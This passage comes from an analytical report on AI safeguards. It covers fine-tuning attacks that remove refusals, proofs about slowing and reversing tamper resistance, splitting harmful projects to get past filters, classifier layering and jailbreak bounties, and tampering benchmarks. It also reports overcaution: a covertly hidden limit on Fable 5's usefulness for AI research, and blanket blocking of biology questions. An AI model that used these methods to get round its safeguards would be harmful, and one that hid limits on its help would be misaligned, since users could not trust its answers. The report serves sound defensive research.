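The table leaves out the cost of finding the right text, which O'Brien and colleagues think could be tens of thousands of dollars. At a hypothetical $50,000, the data would cost about 490 times as much as the computing in the first column and about five times as much as the computing in the second. Making a safeguard slightly more resistant to extra steps would then barely raise the attacker's total cost, but forcing the attacker to find more text could raise it a lot.

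An attacker can train on the same text repeatedly, so more training steps don't necessarily require more text. The 305 million tokens in the *Deep Ignorance* attack came from two passes through one collection of papers containing about 150 million tokens. If beating a safeguard required 18 times as much distinct text, the attacker would need some 2.7 billion tokens on a narrow specialist subject, which might be very hard to find. If more passes through the same papers were enough, the attacker would need only more computing time. The published results don't show which of these is closer to the truth.

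Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle the need for data is. One reason for doubt is that models have recovered unlearned abilities from ten unrelated examples, which suggests that undoing refusals takes almost no special data. A shortage of data protects a model only if the model lacks the knowledge altogether.

Only the first attacker has to collect data, because others can also download the resulting model. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that modified image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. A safeguard therefore has to deter the best-equipped attacker who would be willing to share a modified model, not just the typical attacker.

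The number of such people probably depends on the subject. Many people enjoy removing refusals and publishing the result, and some see it as a service to other users. Far fewer have expert knowledge of biological weapons, the patience to turn it into training data and a wish to distribute it. This is perhaps the best argument that missing knowledge can protect a model in practice, even though restoring that knowledge takes little computing power.

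### A proof that training can be slowed

Rosati and colleagues look for a mathematical guarantee of resistance. They treat resistance in terms of convergence rate, meaning how quickly training approaches the result the attacker wants, and ask what a developer can do before release to slow that training down.

The answer depends on curvature. Imagine the loss as the height of a landscape in which the attacker is walking downhill, with each position standing for one setting of the weights. In a wide, gentle valley the attacker can take long steps. In a narrow valley with steep sides, a long step lands high on the opposite slope, so the attacker has to take short ones. For a smooth, bowl-shaped landscape, the best possible method that uses only the local slope is certain to come close enough to the bottom after k steps, where

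k ≥ √(2 · L · d² / ε) − 1

L is the greatest curvature, d is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the remaining error the attacker will accept. Raising L by a factor of 10,000 multiplies the number of steps by about 100. Real networks have less regular landscapes, but the results for such landscapes also get worse as L rises.

Rosati and colleagues focus on curvature because they reject two other options. One is to increase d, but fine-tuning usually starts close to its goal. The other is to leave the model in a hollow from which training cannot escape, but such hollows are rare and extremely hard to find. They prove that the curvature of the loss cannot fall below a value that depends on the network's weight matrices, the tables of numbers that transform the activations in each layer. A matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different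 directions, called its singular values. Under suitable conditions, a matrix with a very large singular value forces the curvature up.

Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), multiplies some of these values by a large number and adds layers that cancel the effect. Suppose part of a network doubles its input. The developer could replace it with two parts, one that multiplies by 20,000 and one that multiplies by 0.0001, without changing the output. If training then raises the second number by 0.0001, the output doubles, whereas adding 0.0001 to a multiplier of 1 would hardly matter. The attacker must therefore take very small steps, and steps below a certain size are useless because of the computer's limited precision.

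The developer applies SpecDef once, just before release. On a model with 20 billion weights, changing ten layers took less than 15 seconds. The researchers also applied it to an unlearned version of Llama-3.1-8B, changing five layers, and scores on general tests moved by no more than a point. With a multiplier of 10,000 or more, every standard fine-tuning run they tried wrecked the model before recovering the dangerous knowledge. All ten earlier defences they tested failed under the same range of conditions. With smaller multipliers, the attack sometimes worked faster than on an unprotected model, so a developer who set the multiplier too low could make the model easier to attack.

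SpecDef has a serious drawback for honest users because it obstructs training on every subject. A hospital that wanted to fine-tune the model on its own records would face the same obstacle as an attacker. Rosati and colleagues hope that later versions can restrict the effect to particular kinds of data, but they have not yet built such a version.

### A proof that the slowing can be undone

The guarantee holds only if the attacker uses ordinary training methods and does not change the model's structure. Rosati and colleagues then proved that a knowledgeable attacker can reverse the effect, though this makes the model larger.

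The proof has two parts. The researchers first assume that the training data stay within fixed bounds and that the parts of the network other than its weight matrices do not greatly amplify small changes. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices give a developer unlimited control over curvature, so any method that slows training without limit in this way has to act through them. They then show that an attacker whose model is about k times larger can reduce the largest singular value, M, to its k-th root:

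M → M^(1/k)

If M is one million, an attacker can reduce it to 1,000 by doubling the size of the model, to 100 by tripling it, and to 10 by increasing it sixfold. If the developer raises M a thousandfold, to one billion, the attacker needs only a ninefold increase, rather than a sixfold one, to reduce it to 10.

The researchers checked this on a model with 360 million weights whose refusals normally disappeared within ten steps of fine-tuning. With every layer protected, removing the refusals required a model four to ten times as large, depending on the strength of the protection. At the strongest setting, each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. A hobbyist might give up, particularly with a much larger model, but an attacker with a moderate budget would not.

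Rosati and colleagues therefore distinguish safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the protection, from security, where somebody is. SpecDef could stop a business from accidentally removing a model's safeguards while adapting it. But they conclude that no method that works by slowing convergence can guarantee protection against determined attackers.

### What the two proofs leave open

The second proof applies to a broad class of methods, but it covers only protection that comes from the shape of the loss, so it doesn't show that every safeguard is easy to remove. The researchers leave out how far the model starts from the fine-tuning goal because that distance is normally small. This is a reasonable assumption for a model whose ability is hidden behind refusals, but less obviously so for one that never learned the subject. The proof also assumes that the attacker has suitable data. Neither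 result shows how hard it is to supply missing knowledge, so the case for data filtering has to rest on experiments.

Rosati and colleagues exclude from their analysis anyone who has the resources to train a model from scratch or to distil the released one into a new model, as well as attacks that don't change the weights, such as jailbreaks. Even a perfect barrier to fine-tuning would not stop a user from getting dangerous answers out of a model that could already produce them.

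The researchers suggest looking for security guarantees in hardware and cryptography instead. One proposal ties a model to certified chips that refuse to run altered copies. Another encrypts the model so that users can run it without being able to read or change its weights. Casper and colleagues are doubtful about both for now. Tying models to hardware requires specialised equipment that many developers and users could not afford, and current methods for computing on encrypted data can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than leading models have. They add that such a release would not be open-weight in the usual sense, since users could not run the full model independently. Both proposals would stop attackers from altering the model after release by limiting users' control over it, which would also remove many of the benefits of open weights.

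### When the same skill attacks and defends

The argument so far depends on a developer being able to say which ability is dangerous. In cybersecurity this is often impossible. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the person wants to repair it or break in through it. When the work is a crime, it is usually because the system's owner did not agree to it, and a model's weights cannot record whether the owner agreed.

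A perfectly tamper-resistant safeguard would not solve this problem. If the developer removes the skill, defenders lose it as well. If the model keeps the skill and refuses suspicious requests, it has to infer the user's purpose from text that an attacker can write as easily as a defender. Hugging Face's investigators evidently ran into the second difficulty when hosted models blocked their work.

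Biology raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Fewer people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous techniques, so a developer can remove more knowledge before the losses become serious. Still, O'Brien and colleagues note that any attempt to specify acceptable behaviour tends to leave grey areas that people can exploit. They avoided the problem by defining dangerous knowledge with an existing set of test questions, but a developer planning a real release could not do that.

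If a filtered model has a search tool, it can also regain some of the removed knowledge from papers placed in its context. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than other people at finding specialist answers online, and that the same may be true of language models. If so, a filtered model would remain at a disadvantage even with a search tool. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models on complex, realistic tasks.

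### Dangerous projects made of harmless parts

Most of the small tasks that make up a large project may look innocent. Somebody planning a burglary could ask one person when a shop closes, another how much it costs to hire a van, and a third how long the police usually take to arrive. None of the three has any reason to refuse, because the harm comes from combining the answers and only the planner can see how they combine.

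A user can divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, which defeats safeguards that judge one question at a time. Tamper resistance does not help, because the user does not need to alter the model. Removing knowledge from the model helps only if at least one part of the project depends on knowledge with few innocent uses. If every part is ordinary chemistry, programming or logistics, a developer would have to remove an enormous amount of useful knowledge to prevent the project.

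A user could also split a task across models, taking the difficult but innocent-looking questions to a powerful hosted service and the openly harmful ones to a weaker model without safeguards. Testing either model alone would then underestimate what the user can do with both. This also complicates the argument for banning open weights, because some of the help might come from models that the ban would leave in place.

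A user who divides a project into parts still has to know what the parts are, recognise wrong answers and put the results together. An expert could do this more easily than a novice, who would most need the model to plan the whole project. Dividing a project to get round a safeguard therefore probably works better for people who already know a good deal.

A hosted provider has some chance of noticing a pattern across a customer's requests, though not across requests to several companies.

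### Whether filters can recognise every dangerous request

Hosted services rely heavily on classifiers to filter requests and answers. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that such filters face limits that better engineering cannot remove. It reports that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are significant computational barriers to filtering both requests and answers.

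Cryptographic assumptions are beliefs that certain mathematical problems take an impractically long time to solve. Banks and messaging services depend on them because, if they hold, an encrypted message looks like noise to anyone without the key. When a model can read a code that its filter cannot, the filter can't tell an encoded request for a soup recipe from one for a poison recipe. Blocking every request it cannot decode would block harmless ones too.

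The paper concludes more broadly from its results that developers cannot separate a system's intelligence from its judgment. This applies to the common arrangement in which a capable model does the reasoning and separate filters control what is allowed. If this is right, external filters alone cannot make a model provably safe, and the model has to exercise some of the judgment itself.

That claim is about guarantees, and a filter that fails on some disguised requests may still stop nearly all the harmful requests people actually send. A provider may reasonably settle for that. Computational hardness also doesn't show how often attackers will find the requests that get through, or how much skill they will need.

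The result also concerns filters with black-box access, meaning access to a model's inputs and outputs but not its internal activity. A company that runs its own model can examine that activity too, and it can act against suspicious customers even if its filter misses some dangerous messages. The result hardly matters for open-weight models, because users can switch off even a perfect filter.

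## Safeguards for models that stay on the developer's servers

Filters on a hosted model may never catch every disguised request, but users can't switch them off, and the provider can add other safeguards before and after them. An attacker has to get past all of these without access to the weights. The most detailed public evidence on how well these safeguards work comes from Anthropic, which built most of the ones described here and ran or paid for most of the tests.

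### The layers a request meets

A provider can decide who gets which version of a model before anyone sends a request. It can verify customers' identities and offer the riskiest abilities only to those with a good reason to want them. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of vetted organisations. Such controls depend on what the provider can verify about its customers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a US government order barred foreign nationals from both models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it had to shut out everyone.

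When a customer sends a request, a classifier estimates whether it is dangerous. The provider can then block the request or pass it to a weaker model. If the request reaches the main model, the model may still decline it because of its refusal training.

A second classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it, since some requests look harmless until the model starts to respond. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that produces a new score after every token, so the system can stop an answer partway through.

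Some misuse only becomes visible across many requests, such as when someone divides a harmful project into innocent-looking parts. To find it, the provider has to keep records and review accounts later, which conflicts with the privacy that many business customers expect. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to be retained for 30 days, and says it will not train new models on this data. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a later arrangement in which automated checks run on records that stay in the customer's own storage. By default, the customer does any human review. This may work well when one employee of a bank misuses the model, but presumably less well when the customer itself is misusing it.

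The last resort is to withdraw the model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on the day the order arrived and restored it on 1 July. Withdrawal cannot undo help the model has already given, and it cuts off every legitimate user.

### Why extra layers can add less than expected

Suppose two classifiers each miss 100 out of every 1,000 attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second catches 90 percent of what the first misses, so only 10 attacks get past both. A third such classifier would reduce this to one.

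Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 attacks use a disguise that none of the classifiers can detect. Each classifier still misses 100 attacks, including those 50 and another 50 of the remaining 950. Both classifiers miss all 50 disguised attacks and about three of the others, so the pair misses about 53 attacks instead of 10. A third classifier would lower that only to about 50. Attackers look for such disguises, so the classifiers' failures are probably more correlated in real use than on a random set of attacks.

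Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added by replaying a sample of prompts that outside testers had written. Without any safeguards, only 16 percent of the prompts produced a harmful answer, probably because the testers had reworded their questions so heavily. Refusal training reduced this to 14 percent, adding a classifier that checks requests reduced it to 2 percent, and adding another that checks answers reduced it to 0.5 percent.

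*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the mistakes of two classifiers built from separate language models with those of a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's own activations. The two separate classifiers tended to make the same mistakes, while the probe's mistakes were more independent. Combining the probe with one separate classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two separate classifiers, and used less compute.

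An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. But an account with nearly 200 blocked requests is easy to spot in a later review. Account review can therefore catch attackers whom another classifier of the same type might miss, because it can use their failed attempts as evidence.

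### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids content about acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate and reword the examples and add known kinds of jailbreak. Anthropic then fine-tunes smaller language models on these examples and a large set of harmless conversations. When a new danger appears, the developer can change the list, generate new examples and retrain.

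The main aim was to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work across most questions in a field. A novice who wants to build a weapon needs detailed answers to many questions and often cannot tell when one is wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical attacker who has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a project. The chance of getting ten in a row would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which would not be true of a real project.

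In a test of a prototype, 405 people were invited to look for jailbreaks, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a successful one. An estimated 183 took an active part and together spent more than 3,000 hours. They had to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the questions across all their reports.

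The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which would make a product almost unusable, so the researchers built a more practical version focused on chemical weapons. It blocked more than 95 percent of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and needed 23.7 percent more computing power. The 3,000 hours of testing often quoted alongside these figures were spent on the prototype, and the practical version was not tested by people trying to break it.

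The 2026 system closes some of that gap. Further testing had shown that the first generation could miss harmful exchanges because it judged requests and answers separately, so Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that reads the two together. It was more reliable but used 50 percent more computing power. To reduce this, they split the checking into two stages. First, a probe examines every exchange, which takes almost no extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. Only the exchanges it flags, about 5.5 percent of traffic, go to a larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. The complete system used about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to run the combined request-and-answer classifier on every exchange.

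| | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious flaw here means an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system, and none got such answers to all eight. The trend is encouraging but rests on small numbers. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four flaws on average, with roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none.

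Paid volunteers may also be less capable than the attackers who matter most. No volunteer found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system without the probe, but experts outside the bounty programme found one using automated tools and considerable effort.

The refusal rates need similar care because a rate of 0.05 percent is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about biology or chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions. The probe, when used alone, also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

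### How Anthropic designed Fable 5's safeguards

In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of the Mythos model only to selected companies and organisations that defend important software, because it considered the model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the release came less than three months after the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient.

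Fable 5's classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Fable 5 does not answer flagged requests. At launch, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead, and the system told the user about the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. A false alarm inconveniences the user less when a weaker model answers than when the system refuses outright, so a provider can flag more requests. The remaining risk from a determined attacker then depends partly on what the weaker model can do.

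The classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. If a jailbreak gets slightly past the point where the classifier normally intervenes, it should reach only harmless material. Anthropic says a bypass that Amazon researchers reported in June stayed within this margin, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

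Anthropic said in a statement published by IT-Online that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible today for any provider, and that somebody will probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow, so that they work for only a few tasks, or very expensive to develop. Monitoring and the 30 days of records should help the company find and stop a successful attack before many people use it.

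Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposed scale would score how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much skilled effort it takes to use, and how easily somebody could find it. A jailbreak that takes experts weeks to develop could still rate as serious once it is posted online.

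Outside tests before launch gave mixed evidence. More than 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing produced no universal jailbreak. An outside partner also sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and the model complied with none, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. However, Anthropic reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak during brief initial testing. AISI's progress, like the earlier result with experts outside the bounty programme, suggests that hours of bounty testing can overstate how well a system would resist a skilled and well-equipped team. When it released Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak in the most severe category.

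### Restricted access to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also planned to release GPT-6 Astra broadly but reserve its strongest cyber abilities for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). The company considered Astra much more capable at cyber tasks than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was being especially careful after the Hugging Face incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). Some cybersecurity customers got access first and other paying customers were to follow, but the rollout excluded users on the free and cheapest plans (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*).

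Access tiers let a provider filter the public version more strictly, because defenders who need the full abilities can get them another way. They also create a new target, because an attacker who takes over a trusted customer's account or lies to get into the programme avoids many of the filters that everyone else faces.

### What wrongful refusals cost

A cautious classifier often most hinders people who are working against the same dangers as the provider. Vaccine researchers may have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier can't easily tell such work from an attempt to make a weapon, and a capable attacker will try to make the two look alike.

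At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions. In August, Anthropic reported about 85 percent fewer switches to the weaker model on biology questions after it rewrote the constitution with advice from experts and retrained the classifier. The change mostly helped people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Fable 5 still handed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

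The cyber safeguards changed in a similar way. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to let the public use the model to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. It expected the safeguards to intervene about 60 percent less often in an average programming session. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a similar arrangement for the next version, with separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists who need fewer restrictions.

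Anthropic also tried to avoid false alarms by hiding a safeguard. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research, and that it reversed the policy after a backlash from researchers and developers. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Hidden limits would be particularly awkward in security or medicine, where a user might mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the model's best.

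The clearest case of harm to defenders is the Hugging Face investigation, in which a hosted model's safeguards blocked the company's investigators. Investigators often have to show a model the attacker's commands and code, which are the kind of material a cyber classifier is trained to catch. The Hugging Face team used an open-weight model instead, which The Indian Express identified as GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The newspaper says the hosted model was probably Fable 5, but this is a guess.

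A verification programme could solve this problem for organisations that join before an attack. But a company that has just discovered an intrusion can't wait for a provider to approve its application, and many of the smaller organisations that attackers target will never have applied. Open-weight models are valuable to such defenders because using them requires nobody's permission.

How much weight this deserves depends on the field. The Indian Express reports that Dario Amodei disputes the idea that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute. If he is right, wrongful refusals are easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes repair a flaw within hours of finding it.

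### Between hosting and open weights

Some forms of release would give users part of what open weights offer while leaving the developer some control.

Staged access is the simplest of these safeguards and is already common. A developer offers the model to a few users, watches how they use it, and widens access if nothing alarming happens. Casper and colleagues include it among the technical problems that open-weight developers still have to work on, because a period of partial access lets a developer change its safeguards or its plans before publishing the weights. But a hosted trial mostly shows how people use the model as it is, and reveals little about what they could do by fine-tuning it unless the developer also lets trusted testers alter a copy. Even then, a few testers may miss what thousands of users would find.

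A developer could also split the model, with some layers running on the user's computer and the rest on the developer's server, so that nobody outside the company has a complete copy. Speed is a serious problem, because a language model normally produces one token at a time and each token has to pass through every layer. If every exchange with the server took 50 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take 50 seconds longer. A user could also record what the server's layers receive and return, then train a substitute for them. Keeping more layers on the server makes this harder, but also makes the arrangement more like ordinary hosting.

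A developer could instead lock the model to certified chips and keep the weights encrypted everywhere else. Many users could not afford the equipment, and the lock would have to hold on every chip, because anyone who extracted the weights from one could publish them.

Computing on encrypted weights would in theory remove the need for special chips, but current methods can't handle models close to the size of the leading ones. In the usual schemes, the answers are also encrypted, and only someone with the key can read them. If the developer keeps the key, users need the developer to decrypt every answer, so they depend on it much as they do with a hosted model. If the developer gives users the key, they can decrypt the weights as well.

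## Testing whether a safeguard holds

Before publishing a model, developers commonly send it harmful requests and count how many it refuses. This count measures how the unmodified model responds, but it gives very little information about how the model will respond after someone trains it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. On a set of questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the model scored about zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained it to comply and to use biological information better, it scored higher than their human experts, who scored roughly 20 percent.

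### What a test has to specify

The result of a tampering test applies only to the kind of attacker the tester assumed. A useful test report therefore states how much computing power that attacker can buy, what training data they have and how skilled they are. Skill is probably the hardest of these to specify. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that an attacker who can get engineering help from an AI model needs less skill of their own, so resistance comes to depend mostly on how much an attack costs. If so, a test that assumes an unskilled attacker may go out of date while the weights are still in circulation.

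*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should limit their claims about AI safeguards in the way that makers of safes limit theirs. It cites a rating which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not imply that the safe would withstand a longer attack with heavier equipment.

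The tester also has to choose a measure of harm that fits the safeguard. If the safeguard is refusal training, the tester checks whether the tampered model complies with harmful requests. If the safeguard removes knowledge, the tester has to check whether that knowledge has come back, because a model can comply with a request without having the knowledge to answer it correctly.

Finally, the tester needs to measure how useful the model remains. A tester who measured only compliance would count an attack as successful even if it had wrecked the model. A safeguard may also appear to hold only because it has left the model too weak to answer anything well.

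### How the stopping point decides the verdict

After settling all this, the tester still has to decide when to stop the attack. The invented figures below show how much the test's result depends on that decision. They give the harmfulness of a model's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, after increasing amounts of fine-tuning.

| Training steps | No safeguard | Safeguard A | Safeguard B |
|---|---|---|---|
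| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 400 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A tester who stops at 300 steps will find that safeguard A works very well and B is mediocre, but by 500 steps A is useless and B is the better of the two. Two testers can therefore both measure correctly and disagree about which safeguard is better. A developer who wants a good result for A could stop early, and readers would not know unless somebody else ran the test for longer.

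### Two claims that failed a second test

Qi and colleagues showed that choices much more minor than the length of an attack can change a test's result. They examined two defences, TAR and RepNoise. RepNoise pushes a model's internal activity on harmful text towards random noise, and its developers had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

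The original test of RepNoise presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues kept the same model, data and scoring, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. Under two of the training settings, the worst of the five runs left the protected model almost as harmful as the model without the defence. Qi and colleagues reproduced the published result when they used the original order, so the developers had reported it accurately, but it was one of many possible outcomes.

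TAR's resistance also depended on the order of the training data, which led Tamirisa and colleagues to the bug in their own tests. According to Qi and colleagues, Tamirisa's team at first claimed resistance to up to 5,000 fine-tuning steps, while the published paper claims hundreds.

A single failed attack is weak evidence that a safeguard holds. If an attack has a 20 percent chance of success, a tester who runs it once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who runs it five times has a 67 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵), assuming the runs are independent. Even a tester who sees five failures can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent confidence, that the attack works 45 percent of the time. When each run costs little, an attacker can repeat the attack more times than many researchers do.

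Qi and colleagues also found that results could change significantly when they used different training software, adjusted the training settings slightly or reworded the template for the test questions. Their study covered only two defences and, for TAR, only the version meant to restrict biological knowledge. They accept that such defences may still make attacks harder in some cases, and that later versions may do better. Their main conclusion is that the tests can easily lead developers and policymakers to believe that a safeguard is more durable than it is.

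### TamperBench

One response is to put every model through the same set of attacks and search for the settings that make each attack work best. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, using nine kinds of tampering. Some represent a business that accidentally weakens a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Others represent open attempts to remove refusals, or covert attempts that could get past the checks of a company selling fine-tuning as a service. One disturbs the model's internal activity without changing its weights.

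For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 sets of training settings, for a total of 7,560 trials. The researchers then picked the trial that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on general questions by more than 10 percent. An automated judge rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, taking into account whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was.

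The limit on lost ability was necessary because the search could otherwise select a model that complied with every request but had lost its general knowledge. When the researchers searched only for harmfulness, one defended model's score on the general questions fell from 40 percent to zero.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised the harmfulness score above 0.68 while staying within the limit. The covert attacks usually did the most damage, so a developer who tested only the most direct attack would have underestimated the danger for many of these models. Fine-tuning on harmless data also tended to make models more harmful, though by less.

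Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had fitted with defences. Hossain and colleagues judged Triplet the best of the five. It extends circuit breaking by also training the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart. Triplet lowered average harmfulness across the malicious attacks from 0.77 to about 0.52 and hardly affected the model's general ability. But under the most effective attack, it lowered harmfulness only from 0.88 to about 0.87. Triplet would therefore noticeably hinder an attacker who tried one method at random, but would do little more than delay one who tried all nine.

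TAR lowered the worst-case score much more, by 0.21. However, even before any attack, the TAR model answered only about 16 percent of the general questions correctly, compared with 44 percent for the undefended model. These questions have ten options, so guessing would score 10 percent. About eight points of the drop came from wrongly formatted answers and the rest from wrong answers. Because the judge also rates the quality of an answer, some of TAR's apparent protection may come from the model's general weakness. The 10 percent limit does not account for this because it compares each model with itself before the attack, so a fair test also has to compare the defended model with the undefended one.

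The measure of usefulness is also imprecise. Hossain and colleagues used 140 general questions to save computing time, so a score of 44 percent has a margin of error of about eight points either way, which is large compared with a limit of 10 percent. The models are also small by current standards. The study tested refusals, not missing knowledge, so it does not show how well data filtering would do under the same search.

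No set of test attacks is complete, and Casper and colleagues point out that no existing framework comes close to covering everything a user could do to a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning remained brittle against tampering that takes fewer resources and involves no training. A standard test may also encourage developers to build superficial safeguards that pass it, though Casper and colleagues see the same risk in the current lack of agreed tests.

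### Measuring throughout the attack

TamperBench reports how harmful a model can become, but not how long it resists the attack. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, measure each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. They argue that a model that stays safe for 400 steps is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state, and that measuring models only before and after the attack would miss this difference.

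In the invented table above, safeguard A ends at 0.70, the same harmfulness as the unprotected model. Averaged over all 500 steps, harmfulness is about 0.24 with safeguard A and 0.63 with no safeguard, which correctly reflects the delay A caused. But the average for safeguard B is about 0.34, so this measure ranks A above B, even though B is better against an attacker who can easily run 500 steps. The average is therefore useful alongside the full curve, but is a poor replacement for it.

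Dahlgren and Muhamed combine safety and usefulness in one number. At each step *t* they calculate

score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)

The combined score multiplies safety, the share of the WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, by capability, its average result on three general tests. A model therefore scores low if it has become useless or has regained the dangerous knowledge. The combined score is then added up over the whole attack, though the published results are evidently averages, since they lie between 0 and 1.

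Of the 11 models tested, the highest score, 0.358, went to Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, which has no special defence against tampering. The best of the defended Llama models scored 0.321. It used latent adversarial training, in which the developer disturbs the model's internal activity during training so that it learns to behave safely anyway. A slightly later version of Llama with no defence scored 0.316, but with only 100 questions per test, the difference between the two Llama scores is too small to mean anything.

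TAR came last with 0.145. Its safety averaged 0.917, so the model got almost 92 percent of the dangerous questions wrong. Someone guessing among four options would get only 75 percent wrong, so the model must often have failed to give a valid answer. Its capability score was 0.144. On safety alone, TAR would have looked like the strongest defence in the study.

The combined score has its own weakness, because it favors models that had little biology knowledge to begin with. A model that answers 45 percent of the dangerous questions and 60 percent of the general ones correctly scores 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33, near the top of the ranking, without resisting anything. A more capable model that answers 70 percent of both scores only 0.21. Phi-3-Mini's first place may partly reflect this, although Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully prepared training data could have made it more robust.

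### OpenAI's attack on its own model

These studies tested fairly small models that were already public. In 2025 OpenAI ran a much more ambitious test on gpt-oss before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, to estimate the worst that someone else might do with it.

OpenAI's researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used the company's own reinforcement-learning methods, which were probably better than those of most outsiders. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in each field and let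 it use a web browser.

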